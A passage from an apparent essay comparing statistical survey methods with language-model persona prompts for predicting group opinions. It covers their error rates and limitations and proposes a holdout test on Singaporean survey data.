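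This method also has weaknesses. The US census doesn't record party or religion, so researchers must first estimate, for example, how many Black Republicans there are in each age group. The method also pulls estimates for small groups towards its prediction, which hides part of the difference when a group really is unusual. This is another form of flattening. But the method can report how uncertain each estimate is, with more uncertainty for smaller groups, while generating a thousand simulated answers doesn't reveal that uncertainty.

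Simpler methods based on similar principles have already beaten persona prompts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos made predictions for pairs of identities by adding the real effects of each identity, and their error was less than half of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-5.5 would still have a larger error than this method if its improvement of about a third held across all the questions. In Chen and colleagues' US data, an ordinary regression predicted individual answers better than the best language model.

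Neither comparison used the full method, and both gave the statistical approach real answers to the question being predicted. The approach's main limitation is that it needs those answers, so it cannot estimate opinion on a question nobody has been asked. A persona prompt can produce an answer to such a question, though there may be no way to check it.

Researchers could use the Singaporean data to make a more direct comparison. They could set aside some respondents, fit a multilevel regression and train the language models on everyone else's answers, and see which better predicted the answers of the people set aside. They could then repeat the test with whole questions removed from the language models' training data, to find out whether what the models learned about Malays or Hindus extends to subjects the survey did not cover.
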